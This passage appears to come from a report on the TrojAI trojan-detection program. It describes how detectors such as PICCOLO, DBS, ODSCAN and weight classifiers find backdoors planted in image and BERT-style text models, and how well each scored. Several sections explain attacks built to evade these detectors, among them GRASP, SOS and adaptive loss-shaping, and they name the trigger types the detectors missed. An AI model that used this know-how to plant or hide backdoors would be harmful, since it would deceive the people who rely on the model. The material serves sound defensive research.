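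TopoTrigger then describes each candidate by its shape, its color, the number of its pieces and how reliably it changes the model's answer. It passes these descriptions to a small neural network trained on labeled examples to tell trojaned models from clean ones. The developers report that TopoTrigger clearly outperformed other published methods of the time on the models from rounds 1 and 4, and that both added terms helped. They also found that accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of training models. They see this as promising for larger datasets, but it also means the method would lose accuracy in later rounds, which had much smaller training sets.

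### Triggers that are not patches

The equation for *x′* describes stickers well, since a sticker puts the same colors on every image, but it describes photo filters poorly. A filter changes each pixel according to its original color, so no single pattern can reproduce it. Two later methods from the Purdue team handle such triggers by changing the search target.

FeatureRE, published in 2022, works with a network's features, the numbers that represent an image inside the network. Its developers observed that the features of images with a trigger lie on a hyperplane, the set of points that satisfy one linear equation, like a flat sheet in three-dimensional space. Features on this hyperplane lead to the target answer, however different the original images are. FeatureRE searches for a change to the input that moves the features of clean images onto such a hyperplane. In tests on standard image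 collections, it classified 93% of models correctly. Using the reconstructed triggers to repair the models reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 0.26%.

UNICORN, from 2023, keeps the mask and the pattern but applies them in another space. It converts the image with a mathematical transformation, replaces part of the result, and converts it back. For example, if the transformation splits the image into frequencies, replacing some of them can change the whole picture. UNICORN optimizes the transformation together with the mask and the pattern, so one procedure can cover stickers, filters and several other triggers. In tests with eight kinds of attack, its reconstructed triggers had an average attack success rate of 95.6% on trojaned models. This is weaker evidence about detection, because a search this flexible may also find effective triggers in clean models.

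Performers also studied how an attacker could defeat these searches. A trojaned model usually responds to approximate versions of its trigger as well as the exact one, and these responses help guide a search toward the trigger. The performers' GRASP attack trains the model to respond to a narrower range of approximations, which removes much of this guidance. The attack evaded the detectors that rely on such guidance without making the trojan less effective. The testers planted the image trojans by ordinary data poisoning, so the scores from rounds 1 to 4 do not measure how well the detectors would work against an attacker who expected them.

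### Scores in rounds 1 to 4

The table gives the results that Reese and colleagues list for trigger inversion. Each cell contains the AUC, followed by the cross-entropy.

| Round | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 / 0.30 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.91 / 0.34 | 0.88 / 0.47 | 0.71 / 6.19 |
| 3 | 0.92 / 0.32 | 0.91 / 0.37 | 0.65 / 1.54 |
| 4 | 0.90 / 0.32 | 0.93 / 0.34 | 0.61 / 1.35 |

Purdue's cross-entropy was below the pass mark of 0.3465 in all four rounds, and SRI's was below it only in round 4. Indiana's detectors ranked models better than chance, but they would have had a lower cross-entropy by always answering 0.5. A cross-entropy as high as 6.19 means the detector was almost certain of many wrong answers.

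Trigger inversion did not always score highest. In round 1, NIST reported a holdout-set AUC of 0.97 for a team called IceTorch and 0.92 for Perspecta, the contractor that entered Purdue's detectors and later became part of Peraton. With only 100 models, their cross-entropies of 0.22 and 0.28 each had a margin of error of about 0.1, so IceTorch's lead could be due to chance.

Cassandra, which Zhang, Mian and colleagues published in 2020, uses adversarial examples as a fingerprint of the model. It computes small changes that make the model misclassify images in general, on the theory that a trojan shifts the boundaries between classes and leaves traces in these changes. A second network learns to recognize the fingerprints of trojaned models. Zhang and colleagues reported an accuracy above 92% in tests that included the round 1 models. An entry called Cassandra-XF, presumably theirs, got an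 AUC of 0.89 on the holdout set and a cross-entropy of 0.41, which was too high to pass.

Peter Bajcsy and Michael Majurski of NIST built a much simpler detector as a baseline. It systematically prunes the network, removing parts of it, and measures how accurate the remaining network is on clean images. It uses a set of these measurements to predict whether the model has a trojan, taking less than a minute per model. Its accuracy rose from 69.73% in round 1 to 82.41% in round 2, even though the testers had designed round 2 to be harder. Guessing would give 50%. Because accuracy and AUC are different measures, these figures do not show exactly how far the baseline was behind the performers.

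### What made the trojans hard to find

For round 4, the testers applied the decision-tree analysis to 14 detectors, ten from Purdue and four from SRI. The table shows how much each model property changed the detectors' accuracy on average.

| Property of the model | Average change in detection accuracy | What was harder |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training images with the trigger | 8.4% | Unclear |
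| Number of triggers | 8.1% (Purdue) | One trigger |
| Number of classes | 5.4% | Differed by team |
| Passes through the training data | 4.7% (Purdue), 4.1% (SRI) | Fewer passes |
| Accuracy on poisoned test images | 1.8% (Purdue), 7.8% (SRI) | Lower accuracy |
| Amount of rain | 3.7% | Unclear |
| Amount of fog | 2.4% | Unclear |
| Background photographs | 0.9% | Little effect |
| Architecture | 0.5% | Little effect |

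Reese and colleagues contradict themselves on the most influential property, the share of training images that contained the trigger. They first write that higher shares made detection harder, then list lower shares among the characteristics that made it harder. The result for the number of triggers is more plausible, because a detector has two chances to find a trigger in a model that has two. Trojans that worked less reliably were also harder to find, which makes sense for a method that rates a candidate trigger by how consistently it works. But the testers could not set some properties, including accuracy and the number of passes, so neither of those results proves a cause. The testers also had few models with heavy rain or fog.

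The small effect of architecture means only that the detectors did about equally well on the architectures in the round, where the performers had labeled examples to learn from. It does not show how well a detector would work on a design that its developers had never seen, such as a customer's unfamiliar model.

In the 2022 image round, detectors found the filters more easily than the testers had expected, and more easily than they found polygons.

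### Why the scores stayed level

Purdue's AUC stayed between 0.90 and 0.92 while the testers added filters, conditional triggers and a second trigger. The small differences between rounds could be due to chance, and so could SRI's larger rise from 0.88 to 0.93. With 288 test models, as in rounds 3 and 4, an AUC near 0.9 has a margin of error of about ±0.04. The margins are wider for rounds 1 and 2, which had fewer test models.

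The detectors changed between rounds even though the scores stayed level. The testers ran each entry from rounds 2, 3 and 4 on the models from the other two rounds. Purdue's round 2 entries did well on round 2 models but carried over only a little to round 3 and poorly to round 4. Several of its round 3 entries still worked on round 2 models, but none worked well on round 4. A team that kept submitting the same detector would have had worse results over time, so the performers had to improve or retune their methods to stay at 0.9.

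Some results suggest that the detectors became more general. Purdue's round 4 entries did well on round 2 models and reasonably well on round 3 models, although the testers had built those models differently. Reese and colleagues count this as a success for the program. SRI's round 4 entries, one of which had the highest AUC in that round, did not do well on the earlier rounds. The testers measured performance across rounds by cross-entropy, which also penalizes poor calibration, so some detectors may have ranked unfamiliar models better than these results suggest.

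Adversarial training removed many of the natural weaknesses that had caused false positives in round 2. This probably helped the detectors in rounds 3 and 4, and may have offset some of the difficulty that the new triggers added.

Performers also got about 1,000 new labeled models in each round, made by the same process as the hidden ones. Purdue's entries in round 4 show how much these labeled models mattered. After a poor first attempt, the team submitted three detectors that did very well on the training models and poorly on the hidden ones. The next entry did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and it passed. A detector that scored an AUC of 0.9 had therefore been fitted to a known family of traffic-sign models, and a customer should expect it to do worse on a model from elsewhere.

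## Text rounds, 2021 to early 2022

Rounds 5 to 9 tested detectors on models that process English text. In the image rounds, most detectors had searched for triggers by changing pixel colors in small steps. Words can't be changed in small steps, so the performers had to rebuild this method, called trigger inversion, before they could use it on text models.

### Three tasks and their triggers

The models performed three tasks:

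- **Sentiment classification:** the model reads a review and decides whether it is positive or negative.
- **Named-entity recognition:** the model labels the words in a text that name something, such as a person or a place.
- **Extractive question answering:** the model receives a question and a passage, and marks the words in the passage that answer the question.

Rounds 5 and 6 used sentiment classification. Round 7 (nlp-named-entity-recognition-may2021) opened on 3 May 2021, according to *Round7 is Live on the Leaderboard* (TrojAI, 2021). Round 8 (nlp-question-answering-sep2021) followed in the autumn. Round 9 (nlp-summary-jan2022) mixed models for sentiment classification, named-entity recognition and question answering, according to NIST's *trojan detection software challenge nlp summary jan2022 holdout*. It did not involve summarizing text, although Reese and colleagues label it "Summarization"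 in one heading.

A text trigger is a character, word or short phrase that the attacker inserts into the input. Suppose the trigger is "once in a blue moon". A trojaned sentiment model correctly rates "The plot drags and the acting is wooden" as negative, but rates the same review as positive if the phrase appears anywhere in it. The testers used some common idioms like this one and some meaningless combinations of words. Readers are less likely to notice an idiom than a meaningless combination, but an innocent user may type the idiom and set off the trojan by accident.

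The program did not test a textual equivalent of the photo filter, such as a writing style used as a trigger, so the scores in these rounds apply only to inserted text. Researchers had already published attacks of this kind by 2021.

The text models also made more mistakes on ordinary inputs than the early image models. NIST's *nlp-sentiment-classification-mar2021* gives a minimum accuracy of 80% for the round 5 models, which were trained on IMDB and Amazon reviews. The trojans had to work at least 95% of the time. These errors make detection harder because a detector can mistake a badly trained model for a trojaned one.

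### Why a search cannot follow a gradient to a word

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token in a table that gives its embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token in the rest of the network. BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, has 30,522 tokens in its table.

A detector can calculate how to change an embedding to push the model toward a chosen answer. But the new embedding usually falls between the entries in the table and corresponds to no token, so an attacker could not type it. In *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) also point out that the model has only processed the embeddings of real tokens, and its behavior between those embeddings is largely undefined. A search there easily finds points that produce the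 target answer, even in a clean model.

Trying every token avoids this problem but soon becomes impractical. A one-token BERT trigger has 30,522 possible values, and a two-token trigger has about 930 million. The detector would have to test each one on several example texts and for every possible target answer.

### How PICCOLO finds suspicious words

Liu, Shen and colleagues, in *PICCOLO*, developed a method that looks for words likely to belong to the trigger without reconstructing the whole trigger. They belonged to the Purdue team, which used PICCOLO in its entries for rounds 5 to 7. It works as follows:

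1. PICCOLO replaces each word in the input with a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. For a known word, the list has a 1 in that word's position and 0 everywhere else. PICCOLO also replaces the step that splits words into tokens with matrix multiplications. The converted model gives the same answers as the original on ordinary text, but a search can now follow gradients all the way back to the probabilities.
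2. It inserts an unknown word into several clean sentences and adjusts its probabilities until the model gives the wrong answer. The words with the highest probabilities become the suspects.
3. It tests how sharply the model distinguishes texts that contain a suspect word from texts that do not. To do this, it examines how the network's internal representation of a text records the word's presence, and whether the final classifier relies on that record.
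4. If the model is unusually sensitive to any suspect word, PICCOLO reports a trojan.

The third step is needed because the trigger's length is unknown. If the trigger has five words and the search finds two of them, inserting those two may seldom change the model's answer. A detector that required a high attack success rate (ASR) would then miss the trojan. The Purdue team observed that trojaned models are especially sensitive to a few of the words in their triggers, so finding one of these can be enough to detect the trojan.

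The team tested PICCOLO on 3,839 models, 1,907 clean and 1,932 trojaned. The models came from three TrojAI rounds and two published attacks whose triggers change from one input to the next. PICCOLO's AUC was around 0.9 for all of them, and it ranked first in rounds 6 and 7.

### How DBS settles on a word

The Purdue team's second method, dynamic bound-scaling (DBS), does try to recover a working trigger. For each position in the trigger, it gives every token *j* in the vocabulary an adjustable score *w*<sub>j</sub> and converts the scores into weights with a function called softmax:

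α<sub>j</sub> = exp(*w*<sub>j</sub>/λ) / Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(*w*<sub>k</sub>/λ)

The weights are positive and add up to 1. DBS multiplies each token's embedding by its weight, adds up the results, and feeds the sum to the model as if it were a token. The temperature, λ, determines how evenly the weight is spread. The table shows a three-word vocabulary with fixed scores at two temperatures.

| Word | Score | Weight at λ = 2 | Weight at λ = 0.5 |
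|---|---|---|---|
| lantern | 3 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| river | 1 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| the | 0 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

At the high temperature, the model receives a blend of three words, which nobody could type. At the low temperature, it receives almost exactly "lantern". A low temperature therefore gives usable answers but makes the search harder, because the loss changes abruptly from one word to the next and the search tends to get stuck on a real word that is not the trigger. The loss changes smoothly at a high temperature, so the search makes progress but ends at a meaningless blend.

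DBS starts at a high temperature and lowers it in stages. The true trigger works at every temperature, so it should remain within the search region as that region shrinks. At regular intervals, DBS checks the loss, which is low if the current mixture makes the model give the target answer. If the loss is low, DBS halves the temperature and continues from the same point. If not, it multiplies the temperature by five, up to a maximum of 2, and adds random noise to the scores to move the search out of a dead end.

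DBS can detect when it has settled on a solution that is only the best one nearby, which a search usually cannot do. A planted trigger must produce a very low loss, so if the loss is still high once DBS has settled on a word, the word is wrong. After running the search for every possible target answer, DBS compares the lowest loss with a threshold and reports a trojan if the loss is below it.

Shen and colleagues tested DBS on 1,584 models from rounds 6 to 8, using 20 clean texts for each model. They compared it with four other methods. Three of these, ASCC, UAT and a genetic algorithm, were originally ways to create adversarial examples. The fourth, T-Miner, trains a text generator to write possible triggers. The table gives the share of test models that each method classified correctly.

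| Round | DBS | UAT | ASCC | Genetic algorithm | T-Miner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 95.4% | 85.4% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 52.0% |
| 7 | 91.6% | 89.7% | 68.6% | 63.8% | – |
| 8 | 90.5% | 78.3% | 69.5% | 66.7% | – |

DBS's largest margins were 12.2 percentage points over UAT, 23.0 over ASCC, 27.8 over the genetic algorithm and 43.4 over T-Miner. Its lead over UAT in round 7 was only 1.9 points, which could be due to chance. DBS took three to ten minutes per model, about as long as UAT and ASCC, while the genetic algorithm took six to nine times as long. DBS raised many false alarms when the developers removed the step that lowers the temperature, and it missed many trojans when they removed the step that raises it again.

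The developers also tested DBS on 120 models from three stealthier attacks, with 20 trojaned and 20 clean models for each. Accuracy was 95% for an attack whose trigger is a sentence structure and 100% for one whose trigger is a pattern of synonyms. DBS can only return a sequence of tokens, so it presumably found words that happened to have the same effect as these triggers. The third attack, SOS, trains the model to ignore parts of the trigger phrase, so only the complete phrase works. This removes the partial successes that guide a search, and accuracy fell to 87.5%. These figures are probably optimistic, because the developers used a threshold of 0.3 for the first two attacks and 1 for SOS, and a customer would not know which attack to expect.

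The developers also tested DBS against an attacker who knows how it works and trains the trojan so that its loss never becomes very low. A moderate version of this attack lowered detection accuracy to between 80% and 85%, and the trigger still worked about 80% of the time. The strongest version lowered accuracy to between 55% and 65%, close to guessing, but the trigger then worked only about 47% of the time on average. The developers conclude that the strongest version is no longer an effective attack, though a trigger that works about half the time may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

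A recovered trigger can also help repair a model. The developers retrained 60 trojaned models to stop responding to the triggers that DBS had found, which cut the average ASR from about 98% to 6%. Accuracy on clean text fell by less than two points.

### Attention and pooled outputs

SRI's team looked for other signs of a trojan. BERT and similar models are transformers, networks in which each token gathers information from the other tokens in the text, and attention weights determine how much it takes from each. In a clean model, these weights depend on the context. *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (2022) reports that in a trojaned model, the trigger token draws attention to itself regardless of the rest of the sentence. The researchers call this attention focus drifting and built a detector on it. The drift appears only when the trigger is present, so a detector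 based on it still needs a way to find or guess a trigger.

Models for different tasks produce outputs of different sizes. A sentiment model gives two numbers for a whole review, while a question-answering model gives two for every token in the passage, one for how likely the answer is to start there and one for how likely it is to end there. A detector trained on outputs of one size cannot take the other as input. *Task-Agnostic Detector for Insertion-Based Backdoor Attacks* (2024) introduced TABDet, which addresses this by reducing each model's final outputs to a fixed number of quantiles. For instance, it could keep only the lowest, median and highest values. One classifier can then learn from sentiment, named-entity and question-answering models together, because their descriptions all have the same length.

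According to its developers, TABDet detected trojans better than detectors designed for a single task. It was less accurate on named-entity models than on the other two kinds, and it does not work on triggers that consist of a writing style. It appeared two years after round 9, the round it would have suited best.

### Scores in rounds 5 to 9

The table shows the number of models in each round and the AUC that Reese and colleagues list for trigger inversion. A dash means they list no trigger inversion result for the team.

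| Round | Task | Training models | Test models | Purdue | Indiana | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Sentiment | 1,656 | 504 | 0.94 | 0.95 | – |
| 6 | Sentiment | 48 | 480 | 0.94 | 0.79 | – |
| 7 | Named entities | 192 | 384 | 0.92 | 0.83 | – |
| 8 | Question answering | 120 | 360 | 0.92 | 0.84 | – |
| 9 | All three | 210 | 420 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

Purdue's AUC fell only slightly, from 0.94 to 0.92, even though the tasks changed, and the decline could be due to chance. Its cross-entropy was below 0.3465, the pass mark from round 1, in all five rounds.

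Indiana's fall from 0.95 to 0.79 between rounds 5 and 6 is too large for that. The task was the same, but the training set was far smaller, so Indiana's detector probably depended heavily on labeled examples. The comparison is imperfect because NIST also published a second part of the round 6 training data, with 96 models. Even if performers had both parts, they had less than a tenth as many examples as in round 5. PICCOLO and DBS get most of their evidence from the model under test, which may be why Purdue's scores held up.

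Round 5 is weak evidence about progress. Reese and colleagues write that performers solved it immediately and that some of the supposedly clean models contained poison. A detector would have lost points for correctly flagging those models.

In round 8, two entries from ICSI, which worked mainly on weight analysis, had an average AUC of 0.93, slightly above Purdue's best result with trigger inversion. The difference could be due to chance, but the result shows that a very different method could compete on text models.

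Analysts at APL also used a set of decision trees to combine the best entries from all the teams. In round 6, this lowered the cross-entropy from 0.26 for the best single entry to 0.15, and it also helped in the other text rounds. The teams' detectors had apparently made different mistakes. Some of the gain may have come from better calibration, since the analysts trained the decision trees on test models whose labels they knew.

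### Which trojans the detectors missed

The testers applied their decision-tree analysis to rounds 6 to 9. The type of trigger made the clearest difference. The table shows how often the selected detectors correctly classified models with and without a given property.

| Round | Property | Accuracy with the property | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Contains a trojan | 84.8% | 92.0% |
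| 7 | Trigger of the type "word1" | 47.1% | 90.0% |
| 7 | Character trigger | 78.5% | 85.5% |
| 8 | Word trigger | 90.9% | 84.2% |
| 8 | Phrase trigger | 76.7% | 88.9% |
| 8 | Trigger in the passage only | 73.9% | 87.2% |
| 9 | Phrase trigger in a named-entity model | 32.1% | 85.9% |
| 9 | Phrase trigger in a sentiment model | 65.6% | 84.8% |

In round 6, the detectors missed trojans more often than they raised false alarms. The figures in the last column for the other rounds include clean models, so trigger type alone does not explain the gaps. Still, in round 9, detectors with an average AUC of 0.88 classified about two-thirds of the named-entity models with phrase triggers as clean, and an attacker who knew this could choose that combination.

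No type of trigger was consistently the hardest to detect. In round 7, detectors did worse than chance on "word1" triggers, presumably single words, yet in round 8 they detected word triggers more easily than phrases. The task and the mix of teams had both changed between rounds, so the analysis cannot separate their effects.

The results for training are equally mixed. Models with more passes through the training data were harder to judge in round 6, the number of passes made no difference in round 7, and models with fewer passes were harder to judge in round 9. In round 8, trojans were harder to find when the training data contained more poisoned examples, though one might expect the opposite.

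Two analyses also gave different results for adversarial training in round 6. In the decision trees, the method of adversarial training had almost no effect on accuracy. APL's analysts, using a program that searches data for possible causes, found a likely link between adversarial training settings and the best entry's scores. They looked at only one entry and only at trojaned models, which may explain the difference.

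The source of the training text had little effect on detector accuracy in any of the four rounds, but the underlying language model sometimes mattered. Detectors were about five points less accurate on round 6 models built on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and about eight points less accurate on round 7 models built on BERT.

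## Object detection and the turn to weight analysis, 2022 to 2023

In each of the first nine rounds, the Purdue team's trigger inversion reached an AUC of at least 0.90. In 2022 and 2023, weight analysis reached similar scores in some rounds. The testers now fine-tuned most image and text models from public ones, which made the weights of different models easier to compare. A simple classifier trained on raw weights scored 0.96 or higher in rounds 10, 11 and 15, but did no better than guessing in round 13.

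| Round | Dataset | Task | Architectures | Training models | Test models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | object-detection-aug2022 | Object detection | 2 | 144 | 144 |
| 11 | image-classification-sep2022 | Image classification | 3 | 288 | 216 |
| 13 | object-detection-feb2023 | Object detection | 3 | 121 | 185 |
| 15 | nlp-question-answering-aug2023 | Question answering | 3 | 120 | 240 |

### Boxes deleted, added, moved and mislabeled

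An image classifier gives one label for a whole picture. An object detector finds each object in the picture, draws a rectangle around it (a bounding box) and labels it. An attacker can therefore train it to make four kinds of error:

- **Misclassification:** the box is in the right place but has the wrong label. For example, the model labels a roundabout in an aerial photograph "airport".
- **Evasion:** the model draws no box around the object.
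- **Injection:** the model reports an object that isn't there. In round 13, the false object appeared where the trigger was.
- **Localization:** the label is right, but the box sits to one side of the object.

A trigger with a local effect changes the result only for the object that carries it. Reese and colleagues show a herd of zebras in which the model misses the one with the trigger but still detects the others. A trigger with a global effect changes the result for every object of a class, and the attacker can put the trigger in the background. The testers also gave some triggers a texture, which made them harder to reconstruct than single-color polygons.

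Round 10 used only misclassification and evasion, and NIST trained all the round's models on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Round 13 used all four effects. According to NIST, its models were trained on synthetic pictures built on street scenes and on aerial photographs from the DOTA collection.

### Why the older scanners took 50 hours

SSD, a common type of object detector, produces 8,732 candidate boxes for a picture of 300 by 300 pixels, each with a position, a label and a confidence. The model then drops boxes with low confidence, usually below 0.05. Where several boxes with the same label overlap heavily, it keeps the one with the highest confidence. On COCO photographs, about eight boxes remain on average.

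This filtering is a problem for trigger inversion because a box the model has dropped no longer responds to small changes in the pixels. *ODSCAN* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024) solved this by searching before the filtering, while all the candidate boxes are still present and their confidences change smoothly.

The number of possible attacks is a bigger problem. For a global trigger in an image classifier, a scanner such as Neural Cleanse needs one search per target class. For a localization trojan, it would also have to search over where the attacker put the trigger and where the box moves. Two corners define a rectangle, so a 300 by 300 pixel image contains about two billion possible boxes. With *N* classes and *B* possible boxes, there are *N* × *B* × *B* combinations of target class, trigger position and destination.

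Existing scanners took about 50 hours per model on average, according to Cheng and colleagues. That was about 300 times the ten minutes Round 10 allowed.

### How ODSCAN narrows the search

The Purdue team's ODSCAN relies on three observations. First, a trigger rarely works reliably when it is far from the object it affects, so the scanner can search only on and around the objects. Second, the 8,732 candidates already cover almost any region an attacker could choose, so the scanner can ignore the other two billion boxes. Third, a box moves when the label of the candidate on the object changes from "roundabout" to "background" and the label of a candidate beside it changes from "background" to "roundabout". If the scanner treats "background" as a class, all four effects become misclassifications of candidate boxes.

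ODSCAN then works as follows:

1. **Choose likely pairs of classes.** It pastes random patches on or near objects of each class and measures how strongly the model then favors every other class. It keeps the five pairs of victim and target class with the strongest response. Poisoning brings the victim class unusually close to the target class, so even a random patch can push the model in that direction.
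2. **Push all the nearby boxes.** For each pair, it optimizes a trigger that should change every candidate box around the victim object to the target class. The attacker trained the model to change only a few of these boxes, so this rarely produces a working trigger, but those few boxes begin to respond.
3. **Concentrate on the boxes that respond.** It multiplies each box's loss by the model's current confidence that the box contains the target class. A box with a confidence of 0.2 now counts 200 times as much as one with 0.001, whereas both counted equally in the previous step.
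4. **Check the trigger.** It reports a trojan if the trigger works on at least 60% of the images and gives the target class a confidence of at least 0.8.

In one model from round 13, the loss fell only slightly during 20 passes of the second step, then dropped sharply during 10 passes of the third.

The last step reduces false alarms by checking confidence. Some clean models have natural weaknesses that let a patch succeed on more than half of the images, but usually with lower confidence than a planted trigger produces. In a test on 24 models, this check raised accuracy by more than 8%.

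ODSCAN also restricts the shape of the trigger it searches for. An attacker can train a trojan to respond only to the exact trigger, and a search that returns scattered pixels will then miss the trojan. ODSCAN crops the trigger to a polygon, describes the polygon's edges with eight numbers, and adjusts those numbers along with the colors inside the polygon.

A scan took about 431 seconds in round 13, a little over seven minutes.

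### How well ODSCAN worked

Cheng and colleagues report that ODSCAN had an average accuracy of 0.94 in tests on 594 models, compared with 0.61 for scanners they adapted from image classification. The table gives their overall results for trigger inversion on the TrojAI models.

| Scanner | Trojaned models caught | Clean models flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 34.9% | 19.9% | 58.1% |
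| Tabor | 31.8% | 9.6% | 61.9% |
| Pixel | 17.8% | 7.4% | 56.2% |
| ABS | 34.2% | 14.2% | 60.7% |
| ODSCAN | 95.3% | 5.9% | 94.7% |

The older scanners failed mainly by missing trojans. ODSCAN's lowest accuracy was 84%, for SSD models trained on synthetic pictures.

The percentages in this comparison correspond to 265 models, exactly the number in the public training sets of rounds 10 and 13. The Purdue team could study those models while designing ODSCAN, so the leaderboard results on hidden models are better evidence. In round 13, ODSCAN had the highest AUC, 0.926 against 0.763 for the next entry, and was the only entry to meet the round's cross-entropy goal. In round 10, it came second with 0.951, behind an entry with 0.963. With 144 test models, that gap could easily be due to chance. Cheng and colleagues suspected that the round 10 winner combined trigger inversion with a classifier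 trained on example models, but Reese and colleagues call it a customized version of ODSCAN from the Purdue team.

ODSCAN did much worse in later tests by other researchers. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) introduced a competing detector, DistScan, and compared the two. On three attacks that the paper calls scene-level, ODSCAN's accuracy was 50% in every setting, the same as guessing. The researchers then added 360 models, using three attacks from BadDet, a published collection. ODSCAN's average AUC was 0.58, and DistScan's was 0.87.

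The BadDet result is more surprising. Those three attacks make a false object appear, mislabel an object or make one disappear, much like the TrojAI trojans. Cheng and colleagues had not tested them separately because they expected ODSCAN to handle them as well as the TrojAI versions. Developers of a rival method may not have tuned ODSCAN as carefully as their own, but the drop from 0.93 to 0.58 suggests that ODSCAN's performance depends on details of how the testers built their models.

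ODSCAN also needs access to the model's internals. *ODPure* (2026) calls this impractical for people who use a model through an online service, and *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) raises the same limitation. Both propose defenses that work on the inputs instead. This limitation does not affect TrojAI's customer, who has the complete model.

### Detecting trojans from weight statistics

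In most versions of weight analysis, a program first reduces each model to a list of measurements, called features. A classifier then learns from labeled examples which combinations of features indicate a trojan.

The ICSI team used many simple features. For each layer, it calculated the smallest, largest, mean and median weight, how widely the weights spread, and whether their distribution was lopsided or had many extreme values. It could also calculate these for each channel, a smaller group of weights within a layer. Doing so sometimes shows changes that disappear in the layer's average.

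Other features describe the combined effect of a layer's weights. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and the matrix's singular values measure how strongly it amplifies inputs in different directions. For example, a matrix with the rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) triples the first number in the input and leaves the second unchanged, so its singular values are 3 and 1. Training a model to react strongly to a small trigger may change these values.

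No single statistic is enough to identify trojaned models. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether trojaned models from round 11 had larger weights, as one might expect because a small trigger has to override the rest of the picture. It measured the size of the weights with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The average norms of clean and trojaned models overlapped so much that a cutoff classified only half of the models correctly. A random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, reached 64% accuracy when given the norm of each group of weights separately. The norms contain some information about trojans, but Huster and colleagues had no good explanation for why.

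ICSI also used random forests and similar classifiers, with many more features. Its detector scored an AUC of 0.95 in round 15 and 0.75 in round 13.

The University of California San Diego team found a statistic with a clearer rationale, the sum of the last-layer weights for each class. The last layer of a classifier has one row of weights per class, which it multiplies by the features that earlier layers have found in the input. In most common designs, those features are never negative. A global trigger must produce the target class whatever else is in the picture, so the target's row has to respond to a much wider range of features than the other rows. Training gives that row more positive weights, which makes its sum unusually large.

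Suppose the five rows of a model add up to 1.8, 2.0, 2.1, 2.4 and 6.9. Dixon's Q test, a standard check for a single outlier, divides the gap between the suspicious value and its nearest neighbor by the full range. The result here is 4.5 / 5.1 = 0.88, which is above the usual cutoff of 0.71 for five values, so the test flags the fifth class as a likely target. The test needs no example models, but they help in choosing a cutoff because the natural variation between rows differs between architectures. The reasoning holds only for global triggers, because the target's row does not have to accept inputs from every class if the trigger works on just one.

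### A linear classifier on the raw weights

Huster and colleagues, most of them at Peraton, skipped the statistics and used the weights themselves as features. They asked whether a weighted sum of a model's weights could separate clean models from trojaned ones. Their detector is a logistic regression, which calculates the probability of a trojan as

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*c*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *b*)))

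Here *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> and so on are weights of the model under test, and the detector learns the coefficients *c* and the constant *b* from labeled models. A positive coefficient means that a larger weight in that position makes a trojan more likely.

A model can have hundreds of millions of weights, far too many to fit coefficients to with about a hundred examples. The researchers therefore prepare the data first:

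1. They subtract the weights of a reference model, the public model from which the testers fine-tuned all the models of that architecture. They also rescale each tensor, an array of weights that belong together, so that its values have a standard spread.
2. They train a small classifier on each tensor alone, test it on models they have held back, and keep the 25 tensors that work best. Without this step, a huge tensor could crowd out a small but informative one.
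3. Within those tensors, they calculate how well each weight separates clean from trojaned models on its own. They keep the 1,000 weights whose AUC is furthest from 0.5 in either direction.
4. They fit the logistic regression to those 1,000 weights.

Subtracting the reference model's weights makes small changes easier to see. If a weight is 0.500 in the reference model, 0.501 in a clean model and 0.507 in a trojaned one, the clean and trojaned models look almost identical. After subtraction, the values are 0.001 and 0.007. Leaving out the reference model lowered the AUC from 0.96 to 0.90 in round 10 and from 0.97 to 0.90 in round 15.

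The method requires no knowledge of what the model does, so the researchers ran the same procedure on image models, text models and other kinds. Competing teams generally adapted their detectors to each round. The linear classifier led the round 11 leaderboard with an AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.96 for the best competing entry. In round 15, it scored 0.97, and the best competing entry scored 0.99.

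### Two swapped neurons

Comparing weights position by position works only if the same position has the same role in every model. That is roughly true when the models all start from one reference model, but not when each starts from random weights.

In a tiny example, network A has one input, *x*, and two hidden neurons. Each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero. The output layer multiplies each neuron's result by a second weight and adds the products. Network B is network A with its two neurons swapped.

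| Network | Weights into the neurons | Weights out of the neurons | Output when *x* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 2 | 1, −3 | 5 × 1 + 2 × (−3) = −1 |
| B | 2, 5 | −3, 1 | 2 × (−3) + 5 × 1 = −1 |
| C | 2, 5 | 1, −3 | 2 × 1 + 5 × (−3) = −13 |

Models A and B give the same output for every input, but all four of their weights differ. A linear classifier would treat them as very different. A layer with only ten neurons has 3.6 million equivalent orders, and training can end with any of them. An attacker could also shuffle the neurons without affecting the trojan.

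Huster and colleagues address this by sorting the weights within each tensor. A and B then both become (2, 5) and (−3, 1), so the detector treats them as the same. But C becomes the same pair, although it behaves differently. Sorting removes the arbitrary order but also the information about which weights belong to the same neuron.

Whether sorting is worthwhile depends on how the models were initialized. The researchers tested it on models from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate competition whose models all started from random weights. Sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for one set of digit classifiers and from 0.44 to 0.90 for a set of traffic-sign classifiers. In a small experiment of their own, the researchers found that sorting also helped the detector recognize a trigger type missing from its training models.

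For fine-tuned models, sorting usually discards useful information. In round 15, it lowered the AUC from 0.97 to 0.81. The results for round 11 are inconsistent. In the researchers' breakdown by architecture, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80 for one of the three architectures, but on the leaderboard the sorted and unsorted versions both scored 0.99.

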